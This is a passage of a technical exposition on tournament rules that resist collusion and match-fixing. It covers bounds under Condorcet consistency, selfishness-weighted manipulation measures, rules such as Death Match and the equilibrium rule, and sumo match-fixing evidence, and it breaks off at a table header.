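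A rule that reaches 2/n must give the last team no chance of winning and raise the chance by an equal step for each place above last, as the win-share rule does. The limit also applies to larger groups, since a rule that resists groups of up to ten also resists trios.

### What is possible against pairs

If only pairs collude, the second equation no longer applies and a rule may be able to do better, though it cannot exceed 2/3. In the circle of X, Y and Z, any pair can make one of its members undefeated, so if the rule guarantees an undefeated team a chance of α, each pair must already have a joint chance of at least α. The three pairs' joint chances add up to at most 2, so α is at most 2/3.

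To find out what rules can achieve between 2/n and 2/3, Altman and Kleinberg wrote the problem as a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. The unknowns are α and every team's chance in every possible tournament. The programme makes α as large as possible under these conditions:

- No chance is negative, and the chances in each tournament add up to at most 1.
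- An undefeated team has a chance of at least α.
- If two tournaments differ in one match, the two teams in that match have the same joint chance in both.

Six teams can produce 32,768 tables of results, but only 56 are distinct up to renaming the teams, so the programme stays small.

The first condition lets the chances add up to less than 1, so the rule may sometimes name no champion. Altman and Kleinberg also solved the programme for rules that must always name one, and for rules with further requirements. The table gives the highest chance of winning that can be guaranteed to an undefeated team when no pair can gain by colluding.

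| Type of rule | 3 teams | 4 teams | 5 teams | 6 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May name no champion | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Always names a champion | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.567 | 0.620 |
| Always names a champion, is monotone and never crowns a team that lost every match | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| Win-share rule | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.400 | 0.333 |

For four teams, a rule that may name no champion reaches the ceiling of 2/3. It gives an undefeated team the title with probability 2/3 and leaves the title vacant with probability 1/3. If three teams beat one another in a cycle and all beat the fourth, each of the three wins the title with probability 1/3. If all four are in the top cycle, the rule uses the voting caterpillar's probabilities. In the running example without E, if D throws its match to A, A's chance rises to 2/3 and D's falls to 0, but their combined chance was already 5/12 + 1/4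 = 2/3.

A vacant title would be strange in sport, but if the probabilities represent shares of a prize, a vacancy only means that the organisers keep a third of the money.

### The gap between 2/n and 2/3

Altman and Kleinberg left the gap open for larger tournaments, and Schneider and colleagues report that the pair conjectured a guarantee much better than 2/n. There has been little progress since. Ding and colleagues, reviewing the field in September 2026, credit the results on weakening Condorcet consistency to the two original papers and say that later work relaxed resistance to collusion instead.

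The six-team results nevertheless narrow the gap a little at both ends. To raise the lower end, organisers can draw six teams at random and apply the best six-team rule to them. A pair still cannot gain by colluding, because either both teams are drawn and the six-team rule prevents it, or their match does not count. An undefeated team is drawn with probability 6/n and then wins with probability at least 0.62, so its chance of winning is at least about 3.7/n. That is 0.46 with eight teams and 0.19 with 20, compared with 0.25 and 0.10 under the win-share rule.

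The upper bound falls from 2/3 to 0.655 for every tournament with five or more teams. If some rule for a larger tournament guaranteed more than 0.655, five teams could use it by adding imaginary opponents that lose to every real team and leaving the title vacant whenever an imaginary team won. That would give a better five-team rule than the programme found, which is impossible.

The guarantee of 3.7/n shrinks towards zero as the number of teams grows. The important open question is whether some rule can keep it above a fixed level, such as 1/2, for any number of teams.

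### Requiring only that every team can win

Altman and colleagues had earlier tried a much weaker requirement for deterministic rules. They call a rule non-imposing if each team wins in at least one possible tournament. This excludes rules that always choose the same winner or never consider some teams. Every Condorcet-consistent rule is non-imposing, because each team wins in any tournament where it is undefeated.

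Even the requirement that each team can win is impossible to meet with exactly three teams if the rule has to resist collusion by pairs. When two of the teams fix their match, the fix must not change whether the third is champion, so whether a team wins can depend only on its own two matches. Suppose that each of a, b and c can win. Results that let a win must be incompatible with results that let b win, and the only match that affects both is the one between a and b. So a can win only if that match goes one way, and b only if it goes the other. The same reasoning applies to the other two matches, so each team needs one particular result in each of its two matches. Those two results occur together in only two of the eight possible sets of results, so the three teams account for six sets and the remaining two have no champion.

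Altman and colleagues constructed a rule that works for any other number of teams. It picks three teams, a, b and c, and uses the results of a's matches against the other two.

| a against b | a against c | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| a wins | a wins | a |
| b wins | a wins | b |
| a wins | c wins | c |
| b wins | c wins | Set a, b and c aside and apply the rule to the rest |

If one team is left at the end, it is champion. If two are left, the winner of their match is.

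Teams a and b cannot gain by fixing their match. If a beat c, either a or b is champion however their match ends, and if c beat a, neither is. The same argument covers a and c. The match between b and c does not affect the outcome, nor do matches between these three teams and the others. Matches among the remaining teams matter only if the rule passes to them, and then the same reasoning applies. The rule is also monotone, because a, b and c can each win only by beating someone.

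When the number of teams is a multiple of three, this procedure would end with three teams and fail, so the last six need special treatment. If b and c both beat a, the rule chooses among d, e and f using matches that involve at most one of them. For example, it can make d the champion if b beat c, and otherwise use the match between a and d to choose between e and f. Altman and colleagues' version also includes the match between a and e, but its result never changes the champion.

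Many other rules meet the same conditions. With four teams there are 4^64 deterministic rules, too many to check one by one. But resistance to pairs so tightly restricts how the champion can change when one match result changes that Altman and colleagues had to check only 2,048. They found 146 that are monotone, resist pairs and give every team a chance to win.

The recursive rule is a poor way to choose a champion. Team a wins if it beats b and c, even if it lost to everyone else and another team is undefeated. With four teams, d wins whenever b and c both beat a, even if d lost all three of its matches.

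The rule does better if the organisers assign the names at random. With five teams, an undefeated team then has a 1/5 chance of being a, in which case it wins. It has a 2/5 chance of being b or c, and then wins half the time. If it is one of the other two teams, it wins only if b and c both beat a, which has a probability of at least 1/6. Its overall chance of winning is therefore at least 1/5 + 1/5 + 2/5 × 1/6 = 7/15, or 0.467. This equals the best value in the third row of the linear-programme table, so the rule is optimal for five teams under those requirements, although it looks arbitrary.

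Trios can exploit this rule, as the 2/n limit implies. If b and c both beat a, one of the other teams wins, but b can throw its match to a and make c champion. Neither a nor b gains, so this is not a manipulation under the pair standard. Altman and colleagues also considered teams that throw matches to help any third team, and found that the only rules immune to this ignore the match results.

### Would anyone accept such a rule?

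Even a rule that reached the unattainable upper bound of 2/3 would deny an undefeated team the title a third of the time. Schneider and colleagues call Condorcet consistency non-negotiable in sport.

The win-share rule is easier to defend as a way of dividing money. With a prize fund of 280,000 and eight teams, it pays 10,000 for each win, and an undefeated team receives 70,000. Two teams that fix their match still receive 10,000 between them. But the organisers would need another rule to award the title, and teams could manipulate that one.

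Schneider and colleagues accept that weakening Condorcet consistency suits elections, where nobody plays out the pairwise contests. In an election, the win-share rule draws two candidates at random and elects the one that a majority prefers. Brandt and colleagues, who call it the randomised Copeland rule, show that voters cannot manipulate it either, because an honest ranking always supports whichever of the two drawn candidates the voter prefers. Of the rules that treat all voters and all candidates alike and never reward lying, it is the only one that gives a Condorcet winner among m candidates the highest possible chance of election, 2/m.

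Condorcet consistency is also more controversial in elections than in sport, because it can harm voters. Under some voting rules, a voter can get a better result by not voting, which is called the no-show paradox. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) proves that every Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner is subject to this paradox when there are at least four candidates and at least 12 voters. With four candidates and up to 11 voters, a computer search found a rule that avoids it. Condorcet-consistent rules can also reward lying, and *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) extends this conflict between Condorcet consistency and honest voting to methods that produce a full ranking.

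These objections are weaker when a Condorcet winner is certain to exist. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) considers only elections that have one, which evidence suggests is common in practice. In these elections, choosing the Condorcet winner never rewards lying. With an odd number of voters, the only other rules that never reward lying and give every candidate a way to win are dictatorships and random mixtures involving them. The paper concludes that voters should choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

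Collusion among the contestants is also harder in elections. A team can lose to a chosen opponent by playing badly, but a candidate who wants to lose to one rival and nobody else has to persuade enough voters to rank that rival above them without changing any other comparison. The reply therefore works best where there is less need for protection against thrown matches.

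## Would a team give up its own chance to help a partner?

The Pareto standard assumes that D will always refuse to throw its match to A under the top cycle rule, while the strong standard assumes that D will always agree to. Real teams probably fall somewhere in between.

### Selfishness between the two extremes

Pennock and colleagues put the two standards on a single scale with a selfishness parameter, λ. A pair fixes its match only if its joint winning probability rises by more than λ times the larger of the two teams' losses. A rule deters pairs with selfishness λ if no pair in any tournament can gain that much by fixing its match. In the example, the joint gain is twice what D gives up, so D and A would fix their match if λ were 1 but not if it were 3.

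The two older standards are the ends of the scale.

- **λ = 0.** The teams' own losses drop out of the condition, so any joint gain is enough. A rule that deters such pairs meets the strong standard.
- **Unbounded λ.** A joint gain can never exceed 1, so if either team loses anything, a large enough λ makes the pair refuse. The only fixes left are those in which one team gains and neither loses, which is what the Pareto standard forbids.

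The condition is simpler for a monotone rule, because a team never gains by throwing a match. If the thrower's chance of winning the tournament falls by s and its partner's rises by g, their joint gain is g − s. The rule deters the pair if g − s is at most λs, which means the partner gains at most (λ + 1) times what the thrower loses. With λ = 1, a team values its own chance twice as much as its partner's.

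### No Condorcet-consistent rule works below λ = 1

The three-team circle sets a minimum for λ, as it did for the additive bound. Let x, y and z be the chances of X, Y and Z, where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. If X throws its match to Y, Y is undefeated. The pair's joint chance rises from x + y to 1, and X loses x. To deter this fix, a rule needs 1 − x − y ≤ λx. The other two fixes give similar conditions, so the rule has to satisfy all three of these:

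- (1 + λ)x + y ≥ 1
- (1 + λ)y + z ≥ 1
- (1 + λ)z + x ≥ 1

Adding them gives (2 + λ)(x + y + z) ≥ 3. The three chances add up to at most 1, so λ must be at least 1. The argument also applies to non-monotone rules, because Condorcet consistency alone determines both teams' chances after each fix.

If teams are less selfish than this, the organisers have to accept some manipulation. Pennock and colleagues measure it by the amount α by which a joint gain can exceed λ times the loss. Adding α to the left side of each of the same three inequalities shows that α is at least (1 − λ)/3. For λ = 1/2 that is 1/6, compared with 1/3 for teams that care only about their joint chance.

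### Earlier rules need very selfish teams

In the eight-team superman-kryptonite tournament, if team 8 throws its match to team 1 under the top cycle rule, the pair's combined chance of winning the tournament rises by six times as much as team 8's own chance falls. The rule therefore deters this manipulation only if λ is at least 6.

Death Match needs the same λ, because the pair gains 3/14, which is also six times the 1/28 that team 8 gives up. The gain is much smaller than under the top cycle rule, but the sacrifice is smaller in the same proportion.

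| Rule | λ needed with 8 teams | λ needed with 20 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | 6 | 18 |
| Death Match | 6 | 18 |
| Voting caterpillar | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Iterative Condorcet | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Random knockout | no λ is enough | no λ is enough |

With n teams, the top cycle rule and Death Match both need λ to be at least n − 2. For the top cycle rule, λ = n − 2 is enough in every tournament, because the only other profitable fix lets an outsider into the cycle, and that requires λ to be at most n − 2, reached when the cycle has n − 1 teams. The lottery rule also needs exactly n − 2, even though it can pick a team that lost every match.

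The random knockout fails for every λ because the kryptonite team has no chance of winning and so gives up nothing by throwing its match. King of the Hill does well in this tournament but fails in the five-team example, where C cannot win because B covers it. If C throws its match to D, then A, B and D form a cycle and all beat the other two teams, so each wins with probability 1/3. This raises D's chance from 1/4 to 1/3 without lowering C's. Pennock and colleagues found another five-team tournament in which a team can raise its partner's chance under King of the Hill by 1/10 without lowering its own.

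This does not show that every rule that bars covered teams must fail. The most valuable fixes make a partner undefeated, and a covered team can never do that by throwing a match. Any team it has beaten has also lost to the rival that covers it, so that team would still have a loss after the fix. Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang list as an open question whether a rule can bar covered teams, or even just choose from the top cycle, and still work for a fixed λ in fields of any size.

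### A larger field does not make collusion harmless

Under Death Match, the superman-kryptonite pair gains 3/14 with eight teams but only 7/60 with sixteen. However, Pennock and colleagues showed why manipulation remains a concern in large events under many rules.

A rule is dominant sub-tournament consistent if the members of any dominating set have the same chances of winning as they would if the other teams had never entered. Adding a team that loses to everyone therefore changes nobody else's chance. Such a rule always chooses from the top cycle, because the top cycle is a dominating set and its members' chances add up to 1 without the other teams. The top cycle rule, the iterative Condorcet rule, the caterpillar, King of the Hill and Death Match all have this property. The random knockout does not, because a weak extra team can give D an easy first round.

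If 100 teams join the eight-team tournament and each loses to all of the original eight, the original teams keep their chances under Death Match, both with and without the fix. The pair therefore still gains 3/14 in a field of 108, so the largest possible gain cannot fall as the field grows. Neither can the largest possible excess of a gain over λ times the thrower's loss. If that excess shrinks to zero in large fields under a dominant sub-tournament consistent rule, it must be zero in every field.

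Pennock and colleagues proved a weaker result for rules that only have to choose from the top cycle. If one of these rules has an excess gain that vanishes as the field grows, then some rule of this kind has no excess gain at all. To build the new rule for m teams, they add more and more teams that lose to all m and apply the original rule each time. Only the m teams can win. Because there are finitely many possible tournaments among them, their chances in all of these tournaments converge along some sequence of ever larger fields, and the limits define the new rule. A search for a rule that works for λ = 1 could therefore settle for one whose excess gain vanishes as the field grows, but the proof would show only that the exact rule exists, without giving a usable procedure.

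### Rules for λ = 1 with up to six teams

Pennock and colleagues conjecture that for any number of teams there is a monotone, Condorcet-consistent rule that works for λ = 1. They found rules that do this for up to six teams by solving linear programmes.

They describe every possibility for four teams. If three teams beat each other in a circle and all beat the fourth, each of the three must have a 1/3 chance of winning. If all four are in the top cycle, as A, B, C and D are, several divisions of the chances work. One gives A 4/9, B 2/9, C nothing and D 3/9.

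- If D throws its match to A, A gains 5/9 and D loses 3/9, a ratio of 5/3.
- If C throws its match to D, the result is a circle of A, B and D, in which D has a 1/3 chance. D already had that, so it gains nothing. King of the Hill goes wrong here because it starts D at 1/4.
- If A throws its match to C, the four teams form the same pattern in a different order. C rises from 0 to 2/9 and A falls from 4/9 to 3/9. The ratio is exactly 2, the most that λ = 1 allows.

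The search stopped at six teams because the number of possible tournaments grows quickly, and seven teams can produce about two million tables of results. But the conditions for a monotone rule are linear, so averaging a successful rule over all ways of naming the teams gives another successful rule. The search can therefore treat tables that differ only in the teams' names as the same. That leaves 456 tables for seven teams, so a search looks feasible.

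### A score that counts the strength of beaten teams

In December 2025, Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang gave the first known Condorcet-consistent rule that works for a fixed λ (λ = 11) with any number of teams.

They began with a simpler rule that uses only each team's record. An undefeated team wins outright. Otherwise a team with one loss scores 1, each further loss halves the score, and a team's chance of winning is its share of the total. In the eight-team superman-kryptonite tournament, team 8 has six losses and a score of 1/32, which gives it a chance of 1/96. Team 1 has a chance of 1/3. Team 8 could make team 1 champion by throwing their match, and it would give up only its 1/96 chance, so only a λ of 63 or more would deter it. The rule has this problem because it treats team 8's win over the best team like any other win.

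The improved rule gives each team a total equal to twice its own score plus the scores of all the teams it has beaten. A team's chance of winning is its total divided by 14, and the rule shares any remaining probability equally among all the teams. A team that has beaten an opponent with no other losses now has a total of at least 1, and so at least a 1/14 chance, however badly it did in its other matches.

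The proof separates two kinds of fix.

- **The fix makes the partner undefeated.** The partner had lost only once, so its total was at least 2 and its chance at least 2/14. It can gain at most 12/14, while the thrower gives up at least 1/14. The ratio is at most 12, which is λ + 1.
- **The fix does not make the partner undefeated.** The partner then gains at most twice what the thrower gives up, so λ = 1 is already enough.

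The divisor of 14 is larger than necessary. The totals are greatest when three teams have one loss each and the others have three, four, five and so on, and they still add up to less than 12. Dividing by 12 would raise the thrower's minimum sacrifice to 1/12 and lower the partner's maximum gain to 10/12, so the same rule would work for λ = 9. This would help only in fairly large events, because the top cycle rule needs λ = n − 2, which is less than 9 with ten teams or fewer.

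### Bonuses for beating a once-beaten team

In September 2026, Ding and colleagues reduced λ to 2 with a rule that gives extra probability of winning to teams that could make a partner undefeated. They call a team a blocker if it has beaten a team that has no other losses.

When no team is undefeated, at most three teams can have exactly one loss. Four such teams would have played six matches among themselves, giving them at least six losses in total, but they have only four. If there are three such teams, they have beaten each other in a circle.

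The basic score is like the one in the λ = 11 rule, except that each loss after the first divides a team's score by 3 instead of 2, and a team's total counts its own score 1.5 times. The rule then adds these bonuses to the totals.

| Once-beaten teams | Bonuses |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| One | 89/36 (about 2.47) to the team that beat it |
| Two | 13/6 (about 2.17) to the one that beat the other, and 17/12 (about 1.42) to the team that beat that one |
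| Three | 7/6 (about 1.17) to each of the three |

A team's chance of winning is its total divided by 143/12, or about 11.92, plus an equal share of the remaining probability. As before, an undefeated team wins outright.

When there is a single once-beaten team, its blocker has a total of at least 1 + 89/36 = 125/36, and the once-beaten team has at least 3/2. If the blocker throws their match, the once-beaten team gains at most 143/12 − 3/2 = 125/12 on the same scale. This is three times 125/36, so λ = 2 is enough in this case.

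The bonuses cannot simply be made larger, because a larger bonus needs a larger divisor, and every other point then adds less to a team's chance of winning. A thrown match can also change which teams are blockers, so teams might throw matches to collect a bonus or pass one on. Ding and colleagues checked every way a single result can change the bonuses, and used the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol to help calculate the values.

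The table compares the three scores in the superman-kryptonite tournament. The chances are for eight teams.

| Rule | Team 1's chance | Team 8's chance | λ needed with 8 teams | λ needed with 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.333 | 0.010 | 63 | 262,143 |
| Strength of beaten teams | 0.311 | 0.103 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Strength and bonuses | 0.447 | 0.217 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Both new rules give every team some chance of the title unless one team is undefeated. In the five-team example, E loses all four matches but still wins the title with probability 0.064 under the λ = 11 rule and 0.018 under the λ = 2 rule. So neither rule always chooses from the top cycle. Removing the teams outside the top cycle does not repair the rules, because they do not calculate a team's chance as its share of a total.

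The λ = 2 rule cannot achieve a smaller λ without changes. Suppose a newcomer joins a large field of evenly matched teams and beats all of them except i. If i throws its match to the newcomer, the newcomer's gain approaches three times i's loss as the field grows. It is still unknown whether a different rule can bring λ down from 2 to 1.

### Measuring gains as multiples

The additive bound treats a rise from 0 to 1/3 the same as a rise from 2/3 to 1. Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang proposed a multiplicative bound δ, the largest factor by which a pair can multiply its joint winning probability. The circle shows that δ is at least 3/2 for every Condorcet-consistent rule.

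The random knockout has the best possible additive bound on a pair's gain from manipulation, but no multiplicative bound. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, and a fourth team W beats X but loses to Y and Z. A champion needs two wins, and W and X have only one each, so their joint chance of winning is 0. If W throws its match to X, X wins the tournament when it meets W in the first round and Y in the final, which raises the pair's joint chance to 1/3. Because the original chance was 0, no multiplicative factor can bound this increase.

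The rule that uses only teams' records has δ = 3.5, meaning that a fixed match multiplies a pair's joint chance of winning by at most 3.5. A once-beaten team has a score of 1 and the scores never add up to more than 3.5, so the team already has at least a 2/7 chance before its partner makes it undefeated and certain to win. Other fixes at most double the pair's joint chance.

Ding and colleagues proved by induction on the number of teams that Death Match achieves 3/2. Suppose i beats j but is considering throwing the match. Let P be the pair's joint chance if i plays honestly, and P′ their joint chance if it throws. The claim is that P′ is at most 3P/2. With two teams, both chances are 1, so the claim holds. Now take n teams and assume the claim holds for every smaller field.

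Death Match draws its first match from N = n(n − 1)/2 equally likely ones, and each team is eliminated in as many of those matches as it has losses. So N × P is the sum, over all teams, of the team's number of losses times the pair's joint chance after that team is eliminated. The same formula gives N × P′, except that i has one more loss and j has one fewer. The proof must show that N × (3P/2 − P′) is not negative, and it does this by examining each team's contribution.

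- **Any team other than i and j.** Once it has gone, the claim for smaller fields applies, so its contribution is not negative.
- **Team j.** If j goes out first, the fix no longer matters. Since j goes out first less often after the fix, its contribution is not negative.
- **Team i.** Let L be the number of i's losses if it plays honestly, and a the chance that j wins the title once i has gone. The contribution is 3La/2 − (L + 1)a, which equals (L/2 − 1)a. This is negative only if L is 0 or 1 and a is positive.

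If L is 0, i is undefeated, so P is 1 and P′ cannot be larger. If L is 1, i's contribution is −a/2, which is at least −1/2. Let x be the team that beat i. If x is undefeated, it wins whatever i and j do, and both chances are 0. Otherwise x has at least one loss and may go out first, which would leave i undefeated among the remaining teams and make the pair's joint chance 1. So x contributes at least 3/2 − 1 = 1/2, which cancels i's negative contribution and completes the proof.

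### How the three measures are related

Ding and colleagues prove that, for groups of any size, a limit on λ implies a limit on δ, and a limit on δ implies a limit on α.

A group's members cannot give up more than their joint chance of winning, P. If a rule works for selfishness λ, the group therefore gains at most λP, so its new joint chance is at most (1 + λ)P and δ is at most 1 + λ.

Suppose a group can multiply its joint chance by at most δ. If the new chance is P′, the old one was at least P′/δ, so the gain is at most P′(1 − 1/δ). Since P′ is at most 1, α is at most 1 − 1/δ. For Death Match, δ is 3/2, so α is at most 1/3, which is the best possible additive bound.

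Neither step works in reverse. The random knockout has an additive bound but no multiplicative one, and Death Match has the best possible δ but requires a λ that grows with the number of teams.

| Rule, with n teams | α | δ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | 1 − 2/n | n/2 | n − 2 |
| Random knockout | 1/3 | none | none |
| Death Match | 1/3 | 3/2 | at least n − 2 |
| Strength and bonuses | at most 2/3 | at most 3 | 2 |

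A rule that does well on λ can still do worse on α. In the large, evenly matched field described above, i and the newcomer can raise their joint chance by almost 0.58 under the λ = 2 rule, whereas no pair gains more than 1/3 under Death Match. If the two teams share everything, Death Match is the safer choice. If each team values its own chance three times as much as its partner's, the λ = 2 rule removes every incentive to collude, while Death Match leaves some in any event with five or more teams. Pennock and colleagues therefore treat λ as a description of the teams, not as a measure of how good the rule is.

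### What could settle the dispute

A rule that works for λ = 1 in fields of every size would settle the mathematical question, as would a proof that no such rule exists. A computer search could refute the conjecture by showing that no rule works for one particular field size. Also finding rules for seven or eight teams would only make the conjecture more plausible.

Organisers would still need to know how selfish real teams are. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, come close to measuring this for sumo. They examined almost every official bout between Japan's top wrestlers from January 1989 to January 2000. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. An eighth win secures promotion and is worth about 11 places in the rankings, while any other win is worth about three. A wrestler who throws a bout to an opponent who needs an eighth win therefore gives up about three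 places so that the opponent can gain about 11. The two would agree to fix the bout if their λ were below about 2.7.

Many sumo wrestlers apparently lost on purpose to help an opponent. On the final day, wrestlers who needed a win got one about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If all of those extra wins came from fixing, about half of such bouts were fixed. Greater effort is an unlikely explanation, because these wrestlers did unusually badly the next time they met the same opponent. Duggan and Levitt estimate that about two-thirds of the extra wins were returned in this way. They think this was too little to be the full compensation, but they had no data on the rumoured cash payments.

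These figures count against both extreme assumptions. Completely selfish wrestlers would not have given up three places, and wrestlers who cared only about their joint ranking would have fixed nearly all of these bouts. But sumo wrestlers can trade favours more easily than most teams, since about three-quarters of these pairs met again within a year. The extra wins also disappeared when the press investigated match-fixing, so willingness to help a partner depends partly on the risk of exposure.

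Wrestlers in contention for a tournament prize did not throw bouts, but this does not show that contenders protect their own chances. Duggan and Levitt reckon that a win was worth at least as much to these wrestlers as to an opponent seeking an eighth win, so fixing the bout would have brought no joint gain, and even a pair with λ = 0 would have refused. A better test would compare bouts in which the loser gives up different amounts for the same gain to the partner, and find the ratio at which the fixing stops.

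## How many teams can collude?

A sumo bout involves only two wrestlers, but a sponsor, university or national federation may have three or more entrants in the same event. The additive bound extends directly to groups of up to k teams. Because this includes all smaller groups, the bound cannot fall as k grows.

### The minimum gain approaches one half

The circle of three teams shows that under any Condorcet-consistent rule, some pair can gain at least 1/3. Schneider and colleagues extended the argument to larger groups by placing 2k − 1 teams in a circle, where each team beats the next k − 1 clockwise and loses to the other k − 1. With k = 2 this is the circle of X, Y and Z, and with k = 4 it is the seven-team counterexample to the Copeland rule.

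In a circle of 2k − 1 teams, each team beats k − 1 others and loses to the other k − 1. Each team forms a group with the k − 1 teams that beat it. If those k − 1 teams all throw their matches to it, it is undefeated, and a Condorcet-consistent rule must give it the title. There are 2k − 1 such groups, and each team belongs to k of them: its own and those of the k − 1 teams it beats. The groups' chances of including the winner therefore add up to k, so at least one group has a chance of at most k/(2k − 1). By colluding, that group raises its chance to 1, a gain of at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1). The same bound holds if there are extra teams that lose to everyone in the circle.

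| Colluders | Teams in the circle | Minimum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 (0.333) |
| 3 | 5 | 2/5 (0.400) |
| 4 | 7 | 3/7 (0.429) |
| 5 | 9 | 4/9 (0.444) |
| 10 | 19 | 9/19 (0.474) |
| No limit | No limit | Approaches 1/2 |

Schneider and colleagues conjectured that suitable rules could match these figures. They also asked whether a single rule could limit the gain of groups of any size to 1/2. In their simulations, none of the rules they had studied matched the figures for groups of three or more.

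The rules that do best against pairs do badly against large groups. In the eight-team superman-kryptonite tournament, suppose teams 2 to 7 all throw their matches to team 8, which has already beaten team 1. Team 8 is now undefeated, so the group of seven is certain of the title. Without collusion, team 1 wins the random knockout with probability 6/7, so the group raises its chance from 1/7 to 1, a gain of 6/7. Under King of the Hill and Death Match, the group gains 3/4. Schvartzman and colleagues showed that such gains approach 1 under both the knockout and King of the Hill as the number of teams grows.

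### A rule based on rock-paper-scissors

A group can improve its chances with or without making one of its members undefeated. Schvartzman and colleagues began with a rule that guards only against groups making a member undefeated.

To make team i undefeated, a group must contain i and every team that beat i. If those teams already have a joint chance of winning of at least 1/2, the group can gain at most 1/2. Schvartzman and colleagues wrote a linear programme with a slightly stricter condition, which requires that for every team i, the chances of the teams that beat i, plus half of i's own chance, add up to at least 1/2. The programme minimises the total of all teams' chances under these conditions. The minimum is always exactly 1, so the solution can serve as a set of winning probabilities.

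The same numbers are a solution to a game in which two players each secretly name a team, and the player whose team beat the other's wins. If both name the same team, the game is a draw. When three teams beat each other in a circle, this is rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks a team at random, with probabilities that meet the programme's conditions, wins at least half the time against any choice, counting a draw as half a win. When both players choose this way, neither can do better by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Fisher and Ryan (1992) and Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993) had already proved that every tournament has exactly one such equilibrium.

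The proof of uniqueness uses parity. Suppose there were two equilibria. Each would exactly break even against every team that either of them uses. This gives one linear equation per team, with coefficients of 1 for each team it beats, −1 for each team it loses to and 0 for itself. If the number of these teams is even, the determinant of the coefficients is odd and therefore not zero, so the only solution gives every team a chance of zero, which is impossible because the chances must add up to 1. If the number is odd, all solutions are multiples of one another, and only one of them adds up to 1.

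In the five-team example, this equilibrium rule gives A, B and D a 1/3 chance each. These three teams form a cycle, while C lost to two of them and E to all three. The rule is Condorcet-consistent because no team beat an undefeated team, so half of the undefeated team's chance must be at least 1/2, which means it wins with certainty.

### Six teams that refute the conjecture

A group of teams can gain more than 1/2 under the equilibrium rule. The following table shows six teams before and after J throws its match to L.

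| Team | Beats (all playing to win) | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | K, L, Q, R | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| K | L, P, R | 1/9 | 3/9 |
| L | P, Q | 0 | 3/9 |
| P | J | 3/9 | 0 |
| Q | K, P | 1/9 | 0 |
| R | L, P, Q | 1/9 | 0 |

The joint chance that J, K or L wins rises from 4/9 to 1, a gain of 5/9, although none of them is undefeated. Before the fix, P had a high chance because it beat J. Afterwards, J, K and L form a cycle, and each of the other three teams lost to two of them. J's own chance does not fall, so the rule also fails the Pareto standard.

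Schvartzman and colleagues showed that any rule that limits every group to 1/2 in fields of every size would have to imitate the equilibrium rule. Because the equilibrium rule itself exceeds that limit, no rule can meet it in fields of every size.

Suppose such a rule exists. We can use it to build a rule for six teams by replacing each of the six with a large odd number of copies. Copies of different teams repeat the original result, and copies of the same team play each other in a circle like the one above. We apply the supposed rule to this larger field and give each original team its copies' total chance of winning. The new rule also limits every group to 1/2, because a group of teams corresponds to a group of copies.

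For any team i, some run of neighbouring copies covering just over half of the circle has at most its proportional share of the copies' total chance of winning. If those neighbours collude with every copy of every team that beat i, they can make one copy of i undefeated, so the colluding teams must already have a joint chance of at least 1/2. As the number of copies grows, this requirement becomes the condition in the linear programme, where i's own chance counts at half weight. The programme has only one solution, so the six-team rule must come arbitrarily close to the equilibrium rule. But the equilibrium rule lets J, K and L gain 5/9, so the supposed rule cannot exist.

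With 313 copies of each team, the field has 1,878 teams and the trio becomes a group of 939. Schvartzman and colleagues calculate that the chances are then close enough to the equilibrium for the group to gain more than 1/2. They conclude that no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit the gain of 939 colluders among 1,878 teams to 1/2.

The figure of 939 needs correcting because the proof also relies on the rule's resistance to larger groups. For example, making a copy of P undefeated takes all the copies of the four teams that beat P, plus 157 copies of P, or 1,409 teams. The proof therefore shows that no rule can limit the gain of every group of up to 1,409 teams in that field to 1/2. This still refutes the conjecture, which put the limit for groups of that size just below 1/2.

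Schvartzman and colleagues say that the numbers could be made smaller, but a direct search would probably never have found the problem. In their own searches, with up to seven teams, they found many rules that appeared to limit every group to 1/2.

### Limiting every group to 2/3

Under the equilibrium rule, a group can gain at most 1/2 by making a member undefeated, but nobody has found a limit below 1 on the gain from other fixes. Under the lottery rule, a group can gain almost 1 by creating an undefeated team, but it gains nothing from any other fix.

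Schvartzman and colleagues combined the two. Under their rule, an undefeated team wins. Otherwise, the organisers use the equilibrium rule with probability 2/3 and choose any team at random with probability 1/3.

- **The fix makes a member undefeated.** The group already had at least half of the 2/3, which is 1/3, so it gains at most 2/3.
- **The fix does not.** The random choice is unaffected, so the group can gain only through the equilibrium rule, which the organisers use with probability 2/3.

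Under the combined rule, no group of any size can gain more than 2/3. This rule was the first Condorcet-consistent rule with a limit below 1 for groups of every size. If it could be shown that no group can gain more than 5/9 under the equilibrium rule, a different mixture would limit every group to 10/19, or about 0.53.

The drawback is that the rule is not monotone. Suppose five teams stand in a circle and each beats the next two. A sixth team, Z, beats teams 2 and 4 and loses to the others. The equilibrium rule gives the five teams a 1/5 chance each and Z none. If team 1 throws its match to Z, the equilibrium rule instead gives 1/3 each to teams 1 and 3, and 1/9 each to teams 4, 5 and Z. Under the combined rule, team 1 raises its chance from 0.19 to 0.28 by losing, without a partner.

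The rule protects against conspiracies of hundreds of teams, but it is hard to recommend because it rewards the simplest manipulation, which has already occurred at the Olympics. It can also name a team that lost every match as the winner.

### Three colluders

For trios, the minimum gain is 2/5, and two monotone rules come fairly close to it. *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* (Dinev and Weinberg, 2023) shows that the most a trio can gain under Death Match is 31/60, or about 0.517.

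The worst case has five teams. U, V and W collude against X and Y. U beats V and W, and V beats W. X and Y both beat U and V, and X beats Y. W beats X and Y, so if U and V throw their matches to W, W is undefeated. Without collusion, the chance that one of the three wins the tournament depends on which team Death Match eliminates first.

| First team out | Probability | Trio's joint chance afterwards |
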